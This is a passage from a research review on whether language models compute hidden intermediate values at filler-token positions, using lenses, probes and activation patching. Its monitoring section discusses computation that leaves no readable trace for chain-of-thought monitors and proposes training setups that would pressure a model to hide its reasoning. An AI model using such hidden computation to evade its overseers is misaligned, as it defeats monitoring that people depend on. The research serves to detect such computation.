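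Brauer and colleagues argue that the few-shot examples can't account for their gains, because every condition used the same arrangement of examples but the gain varied with the filler's type, length and position. This is a good argument against the examples alone, but the filler could still act as a cue, and a cue's effect might also depend on its type and length. The effect of position is harder to explain this way, because a cue to answer more carefully should have at least some effect even when it comes before the question.

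### Why the studies disagree about filler before the question

Shi and colleagues found gains from filler before the question, and Brauer and colleagues found none. Their experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Shi and colleagues | Brauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Short sums, letters in names, systems of equations |
| Models | 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | DeepSeek V3 (671 billion) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion) |
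| Written reasoning | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Effect of filler before the question | Small gains | No gain |
| Effect of filler after the question | Accuracy of 0% | Gains on all four tasks |
| Effect of more filler | Sharp drop within 70 tokens | Gains up to about 100 items or more on one-fact questions |

Shi and colleagues got 0% because they put the meaningless tokens at the end of the input, and the model repeated them. In the other study, "Answer:" followed the dots and cued the model to give an answer.

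Written reasoning is probably the most important difference. When a model writes hundreds of tokens, a small disturbance at the start can change an early word, and that word can change the whole solution. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the model had to find the greatest integer below $(\sqrt{7}+\sqrt{5})^6$. Without slashes, it wrote a Python program and made up its output, which led it to answer 10,396. With slashes, it expanded the expression by hand and correctly answered 13,535. In another example, a problem about dog walkers, without slashes it again wrote a program and claimed the result was 2, although the program's equations give 0. With slashes, it used algebra and correctly answered 5.

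In both cases, the slashes changed the method, and the model then solved the problem in its written steps. A model that must answer immediately can't write out a different method. The two findings are therefore compatible, and the gains from slashes don't tell us much about dots after the question. An experimenter could test this by giving the same models the same problems with filler in both places, once with written reasoning and once without.

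### What the controls can show

| Control | What each result would imply | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Filler before the question | An equal gain would point to a side effect, since this filler can't hold anything about the question. No gain would fit computation after the question. | Brauer and colleagues found no gain. Baherwani and colleagues found little change in Claude Opus 4.5. Shi and colleagues found small gains with written reasoning. |
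| Filler blocked from attending to the question | If the gain remains, work on the question at the filler can't explain it. If the gain disappears, the filler probably needs information from the question. | The gain remained in Qwen3-235B on multiplication. |
| Scrambled filler | An equal gain would mean that order doesn't matter. A smaller gain would rule out length alone, but could come from distraction or disrupted computation. | DeepSeek V3 lost more than half of its gain on one-fact questions. |
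| Different fillers of equal length | Equal gains would fit extra computation or a general effect of added positions. Unequal gains would show that the content matters. | The gains in Qwen3-235B were similar with ten examples and very different without any. |
| Prefilled and self-written filler | Similar gains would make it unlikely that the model needs to choose the filler itself. A gain only with self-written filler could come from that choice or from discarding harder questions. | The gains were similar in Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. |

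## What can be read from the activations at filler positions?

Researchers use linear probes, or lenses that translate activations into words, to check whether the activation at any of the dots encodes the number 74.

### Lenses and probes

To choose its next token, a model normalises the last layer's vector and multiplies it by its output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

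$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that the lens shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. In DeepSeek V3, the lens turns 7,168 numbers into probabilities for about 129,000 tokens.

A layer that retrieves 74 may write it in the direction that the output matrix uses for the token "74", but the architecture doesn't require this. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for two older model families, BLOOM and GPT Neo. Even where the logit lens seems to work, its output can be hard to interpret because a model may represent the same feature differently from one layer to the next.

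The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output, which for most of the dots is another dot. Brauer and colleagues argue that this biases the lens towards the final output and away from intermediate values.

The logit lens can also suggest content that isn't there. If an experimenter looks only at number tokens, one of them will always rank highest, even when all their probabilities are tiny. The readings are therefore meaningful only if they match the correct number far more often than chance would.

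The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for changes between layers in another way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, introduced it. For each layer, the method calculates how a small change to the activation at position $t$ would change the last layer's activation at that position or a later one, $t'$. It then averages the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

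$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The J-lens should be able to detect a value that a model is keeping for later, such as 74 at a dot, because the average includes later positions. But it identifies only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. It also doesn't always improve on the logit lens. In *J-Lens*, an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2, the right answer reached the top ten only at the last layer, where the logit lens ranked it first.

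A linear probe predicts a label from an activation as $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$, where the experimenter trains $W$ and $b$ on examples with known labels. This lets it find information in directions unrelated to the vocabulary. But Bau Lab points out that a probe needs a set of labels chosen in advance, and that its results may not reflect how the model works. The logit lens has no trained weights of its own, so it can't learn to convert "tungsten" into 74 as a probe can.

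### Attention from the question to the dots to the answer

Attention weights show which positions the answer could draw on. Brauer and colleagues measured them in DeepSeek V3, using 100 one-fact questions per condition. With or without filler, 70% to 90% of the attention from the answer position goes to the system prompt and the solved examples, which leaves about 20% for everything else.

In layer 40, filler cuts the question's share from 15.8% to 3–4%. With ten dots, the question and the dots together get about the same share as the question alone gets without filler.

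The dots give 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers. In layer 40, the later dots also give 19% to 23% of their attention to earlier dots. Information could therefore travel from the question to the dots and then to the answer. Brauer and colleagues describe this attention pattern as a relay.

The attention weights show that information can pass from the dots to later positions, but not what that information is. A hundred dots receive only slightly more attention in total than ten, so each gets about 0.2% instead of 1.3%. The model may be spreading the same information over more positions, or most of the dots may contribute nothing.

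### The order of 74, 6 and 80

The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position on the two-fact questions. They considered only number tokens and counted how often the top one exactly matched the first number, the second number or their sum.

With ten dots, DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 questions correctly. These are the places where each value was easiest to read on those 244 questions, with the J-lens as a check:

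| Value | In the tungsten example | Clearest position and layer | Logit lens correct (%) | J-lens correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 74 | The label "Filler:", layer 50 | 78.7 | 77.5 |
| Second number | 6 | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8 | 59.8 |
| Sum | 80 | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5 | 88.1 |

Since there are 100 possible elements, these rates are far above chance. For each value, both lenses also gave their best result at the same position and layer.

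In the full prompt, the word "Filler:" stands between the question and the dots. If the tungsten question follows the usual pattern, 74 is clearest at that label and still readable at the first few dots. Then 6 becomes readable further along the row, and 80 appears in the last layers just before the model answers.

The causal mask doesn't explain why 74 comes before 6, because both "tungsten" and "carbon" come before the first dot.

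In the table, only the second number can be read most clearly at an actual dot. The label "Filler:" is an ordinary word, but it comes after the question, so the model can use its position the same way it can use a dot's. Some of the gain from filler might come from the label. Brauer and colleagues could check this with a prompt that includes the label but no dots.

The model may compute each value in an earlier layer than the one listed in the table. The logit lens is more reliable in later layers, so the model could compute 74 well before layer 50 but represent it in a way that the lens can't decode.

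The researchers found the same general pattern in Kimi K2, with counting numbers as filler and with 50 dots. They had run DeepSeek V3 with its weights compressed to four bits, so they repeated the analysis with eight-bit weights. The clearest positions for the first number and the sum stayed the same, but the clearest position for the second number moved four places later, a large shift in a row of ten dots. The order of the values seems fairly reliable, but the dot that holds the 6 does not.

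Without filler, the sum was again easy to read at the answer position. The two numbers were fainter there and didn't appear at separate positions.

### When the answer is wrong

In the 756 questions that DeepSeek V3 got wrong, the two atomic numbers could still be read from the activations, but the correct sum rarely could. The researchers combined the readings from all the filler positions into one ranking of numbers per question. The correct sum was among the top two numbers for 21.7% of the questions the model got right and 2.0% of those it got wrong.

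Both atomic numbers ranked in the top two in 34.0% of correct answers and 55.4% of wrong ones. A missing sum leaves more room at the top of the list, so this difference could arise even if the atomic numbers are no clearer in wrong answers.

If the model answered 79 to the tungsten question, the activations at the dots would probably still show 74 and 6. Brauer and colleagues conclude that in such cases the model recalls the facts but fails to add the numbers.

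The absence of the correct sum is only limited evidence that the model failed to add the numbers. Close to the answer position, the last layers are already forming the output, so if the model is about to write 79, we would expect to find 79 there rather than the correct sum, 80. The researchers also searched only for the correct sum, and the model may have added the numbers but got the wrong result.

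The two atomic numbers show that a model can store the right values at the filler positions and still give the wrong answer. A model might also store such values even when filler doesn't help it. Qwen3 480B would be a good test, because filler didn't improve its addition at all. If its filler positions also held both numbers, finding them in DeepSeek V3 would do little to explain why filler helped that model.

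On other questions, the models fail earlier. When the task was to give the last letter of a capital city, the city's name was among DeepSeek V3's top two words in 58.3% of correct answers and 47.9% of wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 57.5% and 41.6%. In some of the wrong answers, the model probably never recalled the city.

### One pass spread over many positions

Filler tokens add width but hardly any depth, so the computation at their positions should look different from written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues compared the two on systems of equations, using 500 questions in each of three conditions: no filler, 25 dots and written steps.

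In one of their problems, bec is 50 and cad is twice bec minus 21. The answer is twice cad minus 29, so the model has to compute 100, then 79, then 158 and finally 129.

Without filler, these values all appear at the answer position, with the earlier ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values are spread along the row of dots but appear in the same order from lower to higher layers. With written steps, each value appears just before the model writes it.

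This is expected from the architecture, since only a written value returns to the bottom layer. Any position that uses a 79 held at a dot must do so in a higher layer, just as it would without filler.

Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on a single task and doesn't prove that the model uses different algorithms. Averaging could also exaggerate the spread. If 79 appeared at only one dot for each question, but the dot varied between questions, the average would still show 79 along much of the row.

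The values are not equally easy to read. The researchers pooled 1,824 correct answers from six filler conditions and checked how often each value was among the top five numbers:

| Step | Value in the example | Among the top five numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number given in the prompt | 50 | 22 |
| First multiplication | 100 | 42 |
| Value of the variable in the question | 79 | 95 |
| Second multiplication | 158 | 86 |
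| Answer | 129 | 65 |

The value 50 is the hardest to find in the activations at filler positions, even though the prompt states it. If those positions only repeated what was in the question, it should have been among the easiest. The value 79 isn't in the prompt and can't come from a fact the model memorised, so the model must have computed it.

### Linear probes on Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues used a different task, in which Qwen3-235B counted the variables in a short piece of code. They averaged the activations over all the filler tokens and trained linear probes at several layers to predict the correct answer, which guessing would get right 20% of the time.

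| Layer | No filler (%) | Animal names (%) | Fibonacci numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 | 48.7 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 53.3 | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| 45 | 41.3 | 60.7 | 51.3 |
| 60 | 56.7 | 65.3 | 53.3 |
| 75 | 56.0 | 70.0 | 54.7 |
| 90 | 48.0 | 69.3 | 44.7 |

At layer 0, the filler activations are the same for every question, so the probe can't recover the code from them. By layer 15, attention has moved information about the code into the filler positions. Animal names also improved the model's accuracy much more than Fibonacci numbers did, which is consistent with the probe scores.

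The differences between Fibonacci numbers and no filler are probably noise. Every score in the table is a multiple of two thirds of a point, so the test set probably had 150 questions, which would give a margin of error of about eight points. Fibonacci numbers did slightly improve the model's accuracy, so accuracy can rise without a clear increase in what a probe can read.

The probes predict the final answer, so they can't show whether the model counts the variables one by one. They may even be picking up something simpler, such as the length of the code. Longer code usually contains more variables, so a probe that read only length might still do better than chance. Testing the probes on code of equal length would rule this out.

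Probing a single filler position in Qwen3-235B gave no meaningful result, but in DeepSeek V3 the logit lens could often decode a number from one position. The tasks and tools also differed, so this doesn't show that Qwen3-235B generally spreads its results across more positions than DeepSeek V3 does.

### Written steps underneath the dots

Experimenters can study hidden computation more directly in a model trained to use filler, because they know which steps the dots replaced. The post *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* examined a four-layer network trained on 3SUM with the same set-up that Pfau and colleagues used.

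In the first layers, the readout at the filler positions showed mostly sequences of numbers. Dots began to appear in the third layer and dominated the final output. But the tokens ranked just below the dot still matched the steps the model would have written without filler. The network seems to compute each step but output a dot in its place.

The post also describes a test in which the model wrote its second choice whenever its first choice was a dot. The model's final answers were all the same as with dots. This result is less revealing because the model could use the second choices as ordinary written reasoning once they were in the text.

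The training data may also help explain why the steps ranked so high. Pfau and colleagues trained their successful model on sequences with written steps as well as sequences with dots. If this network was also trained on both, it would have learned that a written step is the main alternative to a dot. But to rank the right step highly, it still needs some information about that step at that position.

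### Decoding without knowing what to look for

In most of these tests, the experimenter already knew the intermediate value and checked whether the activations contained it, but someone auditing a model usually wouldn't know the value. Brauer and colleagues therefore designed a four-stage method that starts from the activations alone and needs no training or labelled examples.

1. Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
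2. Apply the logit lens to the upper half of the layers. For each layer and position, subtract the average probability of each token over all the questions. This removes tokens that appear regardless of the question, such as those related to the prompt's format.
3. Add up the remaining scores across layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest tokens for each question.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

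If $P_e(w \mid s)$ is the probability of token $w$ in question $e$ at layer and position $s$, the second and third stages calculate

$$\mathrm{score}_e(w) = \sum_s \Big(P_e(w \mid s) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e'=1}^{N} P_{e'}(w \mid s)\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of questions. (In practice, only the 30 highest tokens at each layer and position count towards the total.)

One list from a two-fact question began with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". "5" and "Np", the symbol for neptunium, appeared further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93, so the question was presumably about those two. The list also contained "Californ", perhaps for californium, which is element 98, the sum of 5 and 93.

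The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They saw neither the original question nor the model's answer, but their instructions told them to look for two numbers. These results are for questions the model answered correctly. The target had to be among the top two tokens or the judge's top two guesses, and two-fact questions counted only if both numbers were there.

| Task and model | No judge (%) | Haiku (%) | Sonnet (%) |
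|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter in a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter in a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

The method recovers the values in 35% to 85% of cases without a judge and in 82% to 94% with the better judge. DeepSeek V3's low score on two facts is partly due to the strict rule, because a sum or a near miss in the top two pushes out one of the numbers. In the failed cases, the first number was still in the list 92.5% of the time and the second 77.0%.

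Subtracting the average doesn't always help. With dots, it raised Sonnet's score on two-fact questions from 73.8% to 82.4%. With counting numbers, it can remove useful information, since a "5" in the filler makes "5" common in every question. With ten such numbers, subtraction lowered Haiku's score from 90.6% to 79.1% when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten guesses counted.

### Is the judge reading or guessing?

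A judge could score well by guessing common answers, so the researchers gave it lists from the wrong questions. Sonnet's score for DeepSeek V3 fell from 92.9% to 1.1% on one-fact questions and from 82.4% to 0% on two-fact questions, so the judge needs information from the right list to score well.

The model could still be computing numbers that aren't on the list. Given "boron", for instance, it can supply the atomic number, 5, itself. Brauer and colleagues tested this on two-fact questions, first by removing everything from the lists except the numbers, and then by keeping the words but replacing the two correct numbers with random ones.

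| List given to Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 (%) | Kimi K2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82.3 | 90.0 |
| Numbers only | 36.4 | 73.1 |
| Correct numbers replaced | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| No judge | 35.2 | 74.1 |

Given only the numbers, the judge does about as well as taking the top two. It needs the words to identify which numbers matter. Its score also falls sharply when the correct numbers are missing, and Brauer and colleagues conclude that it selects numbers from the list rather than generating them.

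This conclusion is too strong because, for DeepSeek V3, Sonnet still named both numbers 39.2% of the time when neither was on the list. Random replacements would almost never produce that result, so Sonnet must have inferred the numbers from names such as "boron" or from other clues.

The names also come from the activations, so the method is still reading real information. But "tungsten" at a filler position is a stored part of the question, whereas 74 is the result of a recall. The scores without a judge are therefore safer evidence that models compute intermediate values at filler positions. The equations are the clearest case, because their variable names and numbers contain no clues for the judge and the method still finds the value 82% of the time.

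### What this means for monitoring

Many safety proposals rely on reading a model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning something harmful, but a monitor can't find such signs in a row of dots. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that frontier models already do consequential computation that leaves no interpretable trace in their output. They don't claim that filler would let a model evade a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

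Brauer and colleagues reply that a step missing from the text can still be readable in the activations. Baherwani and colleagues also suggest that monitors with access to activations could detect computation that text monitors miss. There is good support for this on short sums and equations.

It is less clear how far the method extends beyond these tests, where every task has an intermediate value with a short name, such as a number, an element or a city. A plan to deceive someone may not correspond to any single token, although related words could still reveal it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in safety tests unrelated to filler, the J-lens picked up words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that the model hadn't written. A lens also reveals little about how a model arrives at the words the lens shows, as a comment on *A review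 of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out.

The method also requires full access to the activations, so only the developers of Claude, Gemini and GPT could use it on those models. Claude Opus 4.5 is among the models that gain most from filler. Even when a model's weights are public, the method takes far more computing resources than reading text. The activations for one question take up about 50 megabytes, and the researchers needed three or four high-end graphics processors to run the models.

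None of the models was trained under pressure to hide its computation. A commenter on the 3SUM post raises this objection about the small network. Replacing each written step with one dot doesn't push the network to change its internal calculation, so it is unsurprising that the steps remain readable. The commenter proposes harder tests, such as giving a model fewer dots than it has steps, or training it alongside a second model whose task is to infer the answer from the first model's visible tokens. That setup would test activation monitoring only if the second model also read the activations at the dots.

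## Does the answer depend on what is stored at those positions?

A lens may decode 74 from a dot's activations even if the model doesn't use that dot when it answers. Activation patching can test whether the answer depends on the dots' activations by copying them from one run of the model into another.

### Beethoven's dots in Mozart's question

For example, suppose one prompt is the question "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", followed by a row of dots. Mozart died at 35, so the answer is 128. A second prompt is the same except that it names Beethoven, who died at 56, so its answer is 149. The Mozart prompt is the target, which receives activations from the Beethoven prompt, the donor.

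1. The experimenter matches the pair. Both prompts have the same examples, the same added number and the same dots, and they differ only in the fact. The two names should also take up the same number of tokens, so that the dots line up.
2. The model processes the donor prompt, and the experimenter saves the keys and values at the dots.
3. The model processes the target prompt, and the experimenter overwrites the keys and values at its dots with the saved ones. Every other position keeps its own, including the position of "Mozart".
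4. The model predicts its next token from this mixed cache.
5. The experimenter compares the prediction with the one from the unmodified target run.

This version is a KV-cache transplant. Swapping the cache at every layer replaces everything that later positions could get from the dots. An experimenter can also swap the cache at only some layers, or for only some of the dots, to find out which ones matter.

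If the dots hold Beethoven's age and the model uses it, 149 should become more likely. When the model answers 149, the transplant has produced a full swap. A weaker effect shows up in the rank of 149 among the roughly 129,000 tokens in the vocabulary, where rank 1 is the most likely token.

### What the transplants changed

Brauer and colleagues ran this test on DeepSeek V3 with 500 pairs of one-fact questions and 100 dots as filler. The donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11, and the model gave that answer outright in 13% of cases. The rate was 22% in pairs where the model got the donor question right and the target question wrong, perhaps because a weak calculation is easier to override. Using counting numbers instead of dots gave similar results, and the effect grew with the length of the filler.

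The model had to recall a fact in that test, so the researchers repeated the transplant with 409 pairs of questions from the systems of equations, where it has to compute the value. Both questions in a pair ask for the same final arithmetic, but the variable has a different value in each. For example, both might ask for twice cad minus 29. If cad is 79 in the target and 60 in the donor, the correct answers are 129 and 91. If the model uses the value from the transplanted dots, it should answer 91 to the target question.

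The transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model gave that answer in 6.4% of cases. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, so in about 28% it switched to some other number. Those switches may only reflect damage to the calculation.

The two-fact questions allowed a more precise test. The researchers did essentially the iron transplant, using pairs of questions that share one element and differ in the other, such as "tungsten plus carbon" and "iron plus carbon". The model had answered both questions in each pair correctly. The filler had 50 dots and took up 53 positions. The researchers used the logit lens to find positions where, in at least one layer, the first number was the top number in more than 15% of correct examples. They found 12 such positions for the first number and 16 for the second, and a position could count for both. They then transplanted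 all the filler, only those positions, or only the rest.

| Positions replaced | First number differs: places gained by the donor's answer | Full swaps (%) | Second number differs: places gained | Full swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 | 7.4 | 58 | 2.8 |
| Those where the lens finds the number (12 or 16) | 65 | 4.4 | 49 | 1.1 |
| The others (41 or 37) | 12 | 0.0 | 12 | 0.2 |

Replacing just 12 positions recovered 93% of the full shift for the first number, and replacing 16 recovered 85% for the second. The remaining positions did little, even though there were many more of them. (The partial shifts add up to more than the full one because the effects of separate patches don't simply add.)

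Brauer and colleagues conclude that the order in which the numbers appear along the dots is a real feature of the computation, not an artefact of the lens. The table supports this well, because the positions the lens marked should have mattered no more than the others if it had picked up numbers the model never uses. The remaining alternative is that the answer position attends most to those 12 dots, so anything placed there has more influence. Transplanting 12 other positions that receive as much attention would test this.

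### Why there are so few full swaps

After the transplant, 149 still ranked only eleventh among the model's next-token predictions in a typical one-fact pair. One likely reason is that the question still contains "Mozart", so the answer position can attend to it directly and work out 128, while the dots favour 149. A model that normally combines both sources would often stay with 128 or end up somewhere in between.

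The word "Answer:" may also preserve some of the old information. It comes after the dots, so its keys and values depend on them. If the model processed that word before the swap, those keys and values still reflect Mozart's dots.

DeepSeek V3 answers about 72% of the one-fact questions correctly with 100 dots, so the dots in roughly a quarter of the donor runs may have held a wrong number. Those errors can't explain much of the gap, because even if every full swap came from a correct donor, the full-swap rate among correct donors would be only about 18%.

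So a low rate of full swaps doesn't show that the dots are unimportant. But the ranks may make their influence look larger than it is. If the model gives 128 a probability of 97%, all the other tokens share the remaining 3%. The answer 149 could then climb from rank 96 to rank 11 without its probability exceeding 0.3%.

Logits give a better measure of the size of the effect. Let $\ell$ be a token's logit before the transplant and $\ell'$ its logit afterwards. Then

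$$\Delta = (\ell'_{149} - \ell'_{128}) - (\ell_{149} - \ell_{128})$$

measures how far the transplant moved the model from 128 towards 149. A $\Delta$ of 2.3 multiplies the odds of 149 against 128 by ten, whatever the ranks are.

A rank of 11 also doesn't show how exact the information in the dots is. If the dots conveyed only that the person died in his fifties, all ten numbers from 143 to 152 would become more likely, and 149 could easily rank around 11th. The full swaps fit this explanation less well. A model that had only the decade would produce exactly 149 about one time in ten even if the question had no influence, and the observed rate was 13% with the question still in place. Checking whether the probabilities of 147 and 151 rise as much as that of 149 would settle this.

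The dots might pass on the number 56, or they might pass on the name "Beethoven", from which the model then recalls 56 at the answer position. Either would raise 149. Brauer and colleagues decoded element names as well as atomic numbers from filler positions, so a transplant probably moves both the name and the number.

A different donor question could distinguish between the two possibilities. Barium is element 56, so "What is the atomic number of barium plus 93?" also has the answer 149. If the dots from the barium question made 149 more likely in the Mozart question as much as the dots from the Beethoven question did, they would most likely be passing on the number, because the Mozart question asks for an age at death and barium doesn't have one.

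The equations allow a similar check. In the target, cad is twice 50 minus 21. Suppose that in the donor it is twice 40 minus 20, which gives 60 and a final answer of 91. If the dots passed on only the 40, the target would double it and subtract 21, giving 59 and a final answer of 89. If 91 became more likely but 89 did not, that would suggest the dots passed on the computed value, 60.

Despite these gaps, the transplants are the best evidence so far that the answer depends on what is stored at the filler positions. In DeepSeek V3, the answer depends partly on information stored there about the particular problem. Dependence alone doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, so an experimenter could also compare transplants on questions the model can answer without dots and on questions it gets right only with them.

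### Animal names inside a row of Fibonacci numbers

Baherwani and colleagues used patching to study why animal names help Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code much more than Fibonacci numbers do. The researchers ran the model with Fibonacci numbers but replaced the residual stream at the filler positions with activations from a run with animal names. They then calculated how much of the difference in accuracy the patch recovered:

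$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with patch} - \text{accuracy with Fibonacci}}{\text{accuracy with animals} - \text{accuracy with Fibonacci}}$$

In the 94-layer model, patches at layers 0 to 30 recovered more than 90% of the gap. From layer 70 upwards, recovery was negative, meaning the model did worse with the patch than with Fibonacci numbers alone. Patching a single position wasn't enough at any layer, so the benefit seems to come from the sequence as a whole.

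Patching at the lowest layers is almost guaranteed to succeed. At layer 0, the activation at a filler position is little more than the token's embedding, so patching it practically turns the Fibonacci numbers back into animal names. Patches nearer layer 30 are more informative, because the filler positions there also hold information about the code. But those activations still reflect the animal names, and either kind of information could produce the gain. Baherwani and colleagues similarly suggest that early activations may steer later computation without containing any useful intermediate result.

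Late patches may do harm for mundane reasons. In the last layers, the activations at a filler position mostly serve to predict the next piece of filler. A late patch also leaves the lower layers unchanged, so later positions receive Fibonacci numbers from those layers and animal names from the patched ones, a combination that never occurs in ordinary use.

This experiment compares two kinds of filler, whereas the transplants in DeepSeek V3 compare two problems, so it can't show that the answer depends on anything specific to the code. Taking the animal-name activations from a run on a different piece of code could test this. If accuracy still rose by the same amount, the animal names would be acting as a cue. If the model started giving the count for the other piece of code, the filler would be supplying a result.

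### Written steps

The same kind of test is useful on written reasoning, where a model has an obvious place to keep its results. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B short problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+4, A=?". The model first writes that B is 6, then that A is 1+6, and finally that A is 7.

The researchers took activations from one problem and put them into another, covering one equation and four layers at a time. They kept the text the same and let the model generate only the number they were interested in. For example, B might be 4 in the text while the activations at those tokens came from a problem where B is 6. Replacing the activations at the written steps often changed the final answer to that of the problem they came from, but replacing those at the original problem statement had little effect.

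They also found that Qwen could hold a value without using it. Before any reasoning had begun, a linear probe could recover the value of B from the activations in about half of the problems, even though there were ten possible digits. But when they patched the equation for B in the problem statement, the value that Qwen later wrote for B hardly ever changed. Qwen apparently worked it out again from the written steps. In some other models, the early value weakly influenced the written one.

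In this experiment, a successful patch at a written digit in the lowest layers is weak evidence of hidden state, because replacing the activation at a written 4 with one from a written 6 is almost the same as changing the digit. It shows mainly that the model uses the text it has written. A successful patch at a row of dots is stronger evidence, because the dots contain no digits to change.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) describe written reasoning tokens as variables in a computer program, where changing a variable's value changes every later step that reads it. Brauer and colleagues report that they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic tasks and found that it used its written intermediate values in this way. The model could also keep the values in latent tokens that it was trained to use instead of text.

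### One reasoning token in a direct answer

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* reports results that appear much stronger. The researchers copied the activation at a single reasoning token into a run in which Llama 3.1 8B answered directly. For 99.5% of the GSM8K problems, at least one such patch led to the right answer. Without a patch, the model got 8.7% right when it answered directly and 84.6% when it reasoned first.

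However, the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at half of the layers. For 100 tokens, that comes to about 1,600 attempts per problem, and one success was enough. The patched model could also write up to 400 tokens, so it often ignored the instruction to give only a number and began to reason. How often a patch worked depended heavily on what the model wrote next:

| What the model wrote after the patch | Correct (%) |
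|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 62.5 |
| Equations with little text | 51.8 |
| Shortened reasoning | 36.6 |
| Only a final answer | 10.8 |

When the model gave only an answer, its accuracy was barely above the 8.7% it reached without a patch. Most of the successes therefore came from runs in which the patch got the model to write out its working. The patch could do this by acting as a cue, without the activation containing any part of the solution.

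The success rates for different tokens also suggest that the patches didn't help by delivering intermediate values. If they had, patches from the results of calculations should have been among the most successful, but they worked only 19.2% of the time, compared with 41.8% for patches from verbs.

A few of the last reasoning tokens may well hold the answer, since they are closest to where it is written. Among runs that gave only an answer, patches from the last quarter of the reasoning produced the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 8% to 9% for patches from earlier tokens.

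To check that a random disturbance couldn't explain their results, the researchers replaced each patch that had worked with a random vector of the same size. Only 20.7% of these vectors still led to the right answer. So the content of the activation matters, but that content could be an instruction to write out the steps.

### Vectors that the model feeds back to itself

Some models reason in vectors instead of words. Researchers used a method called CODI to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to do this. The model produces six vectors before it answers, and takes each one as its next input. Each vector therefore re-enters at the bottom layer, like a written token and unlike a value computed at a dot.

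The researchers tested problems with three steps. If a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and each member then recruits 2 more, the steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Using the logit lens, they usually found the first result in the third vector and the second in the fifth.

The researchers then replaced each of these vectors with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when the other problems had the same intermediate value and fell when they had a different one. Averaging obscures the names, wording and original numbers, so this comparison serves the same purpose as the barium test. The vector contributes mainly the intermediate value to the answer.

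They also checked whether the answer changed to the value the patch implied. If the fifth vector stands for 20 instead of 16, the model should answer 28. These patches produced the expected answer far more often than a random vector did, but still in a minority of cases, similar to the low rate of full swaps with dots. Here too, the prompt still contained the original numbers.

A final experiment removed the numbers in the question as a competing source. The researchers averaged the activations at the prompt over 50 versions of each problem with different numbers, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the original stored vectors back restored about 20 percentage points of its usual 55% accuracy. Vectors from other problems worked just as well if those problems had the same intermediate values, but not at all if the values differed. The stored values are therefore sometimes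 enough for the model to finish the calculation without the numbers in the question.

This is stronger evidence than anyone has for dots, but storing results was much easier for this model to learn. It was trained to match its own written reasoning, using vectors meant to hold results, whereas DeepSeek V3 was never trained to store atomic numbers at a row of dots.

### When the patch changes the mechanism

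A transplant creates a state that never arises in normal use, since no real prompt has a question that mentions Mozart and dots that store information about Beethoven. The model may handle this state differently from an ordinary one. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker et al., 2026) shows how much that difference can matter.

In one study, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, added three-digit numbers in written steps. The researchers changed a digit in one step, for example turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the next sum changed to match. Across all steps, it did so 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original number instead of the changed one about half the time.

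For one of the steps, they patched in the altered number at different layers instead of changing the text. The model mostly gave the altered sum when the patch was in layers 5 to 19, and the original sum when it was in a lower or higher layer. An experimenter who tried only layer 2 would therefore conclude that the model doesn't use the number, even though patching layer 12 would suggest that it does.

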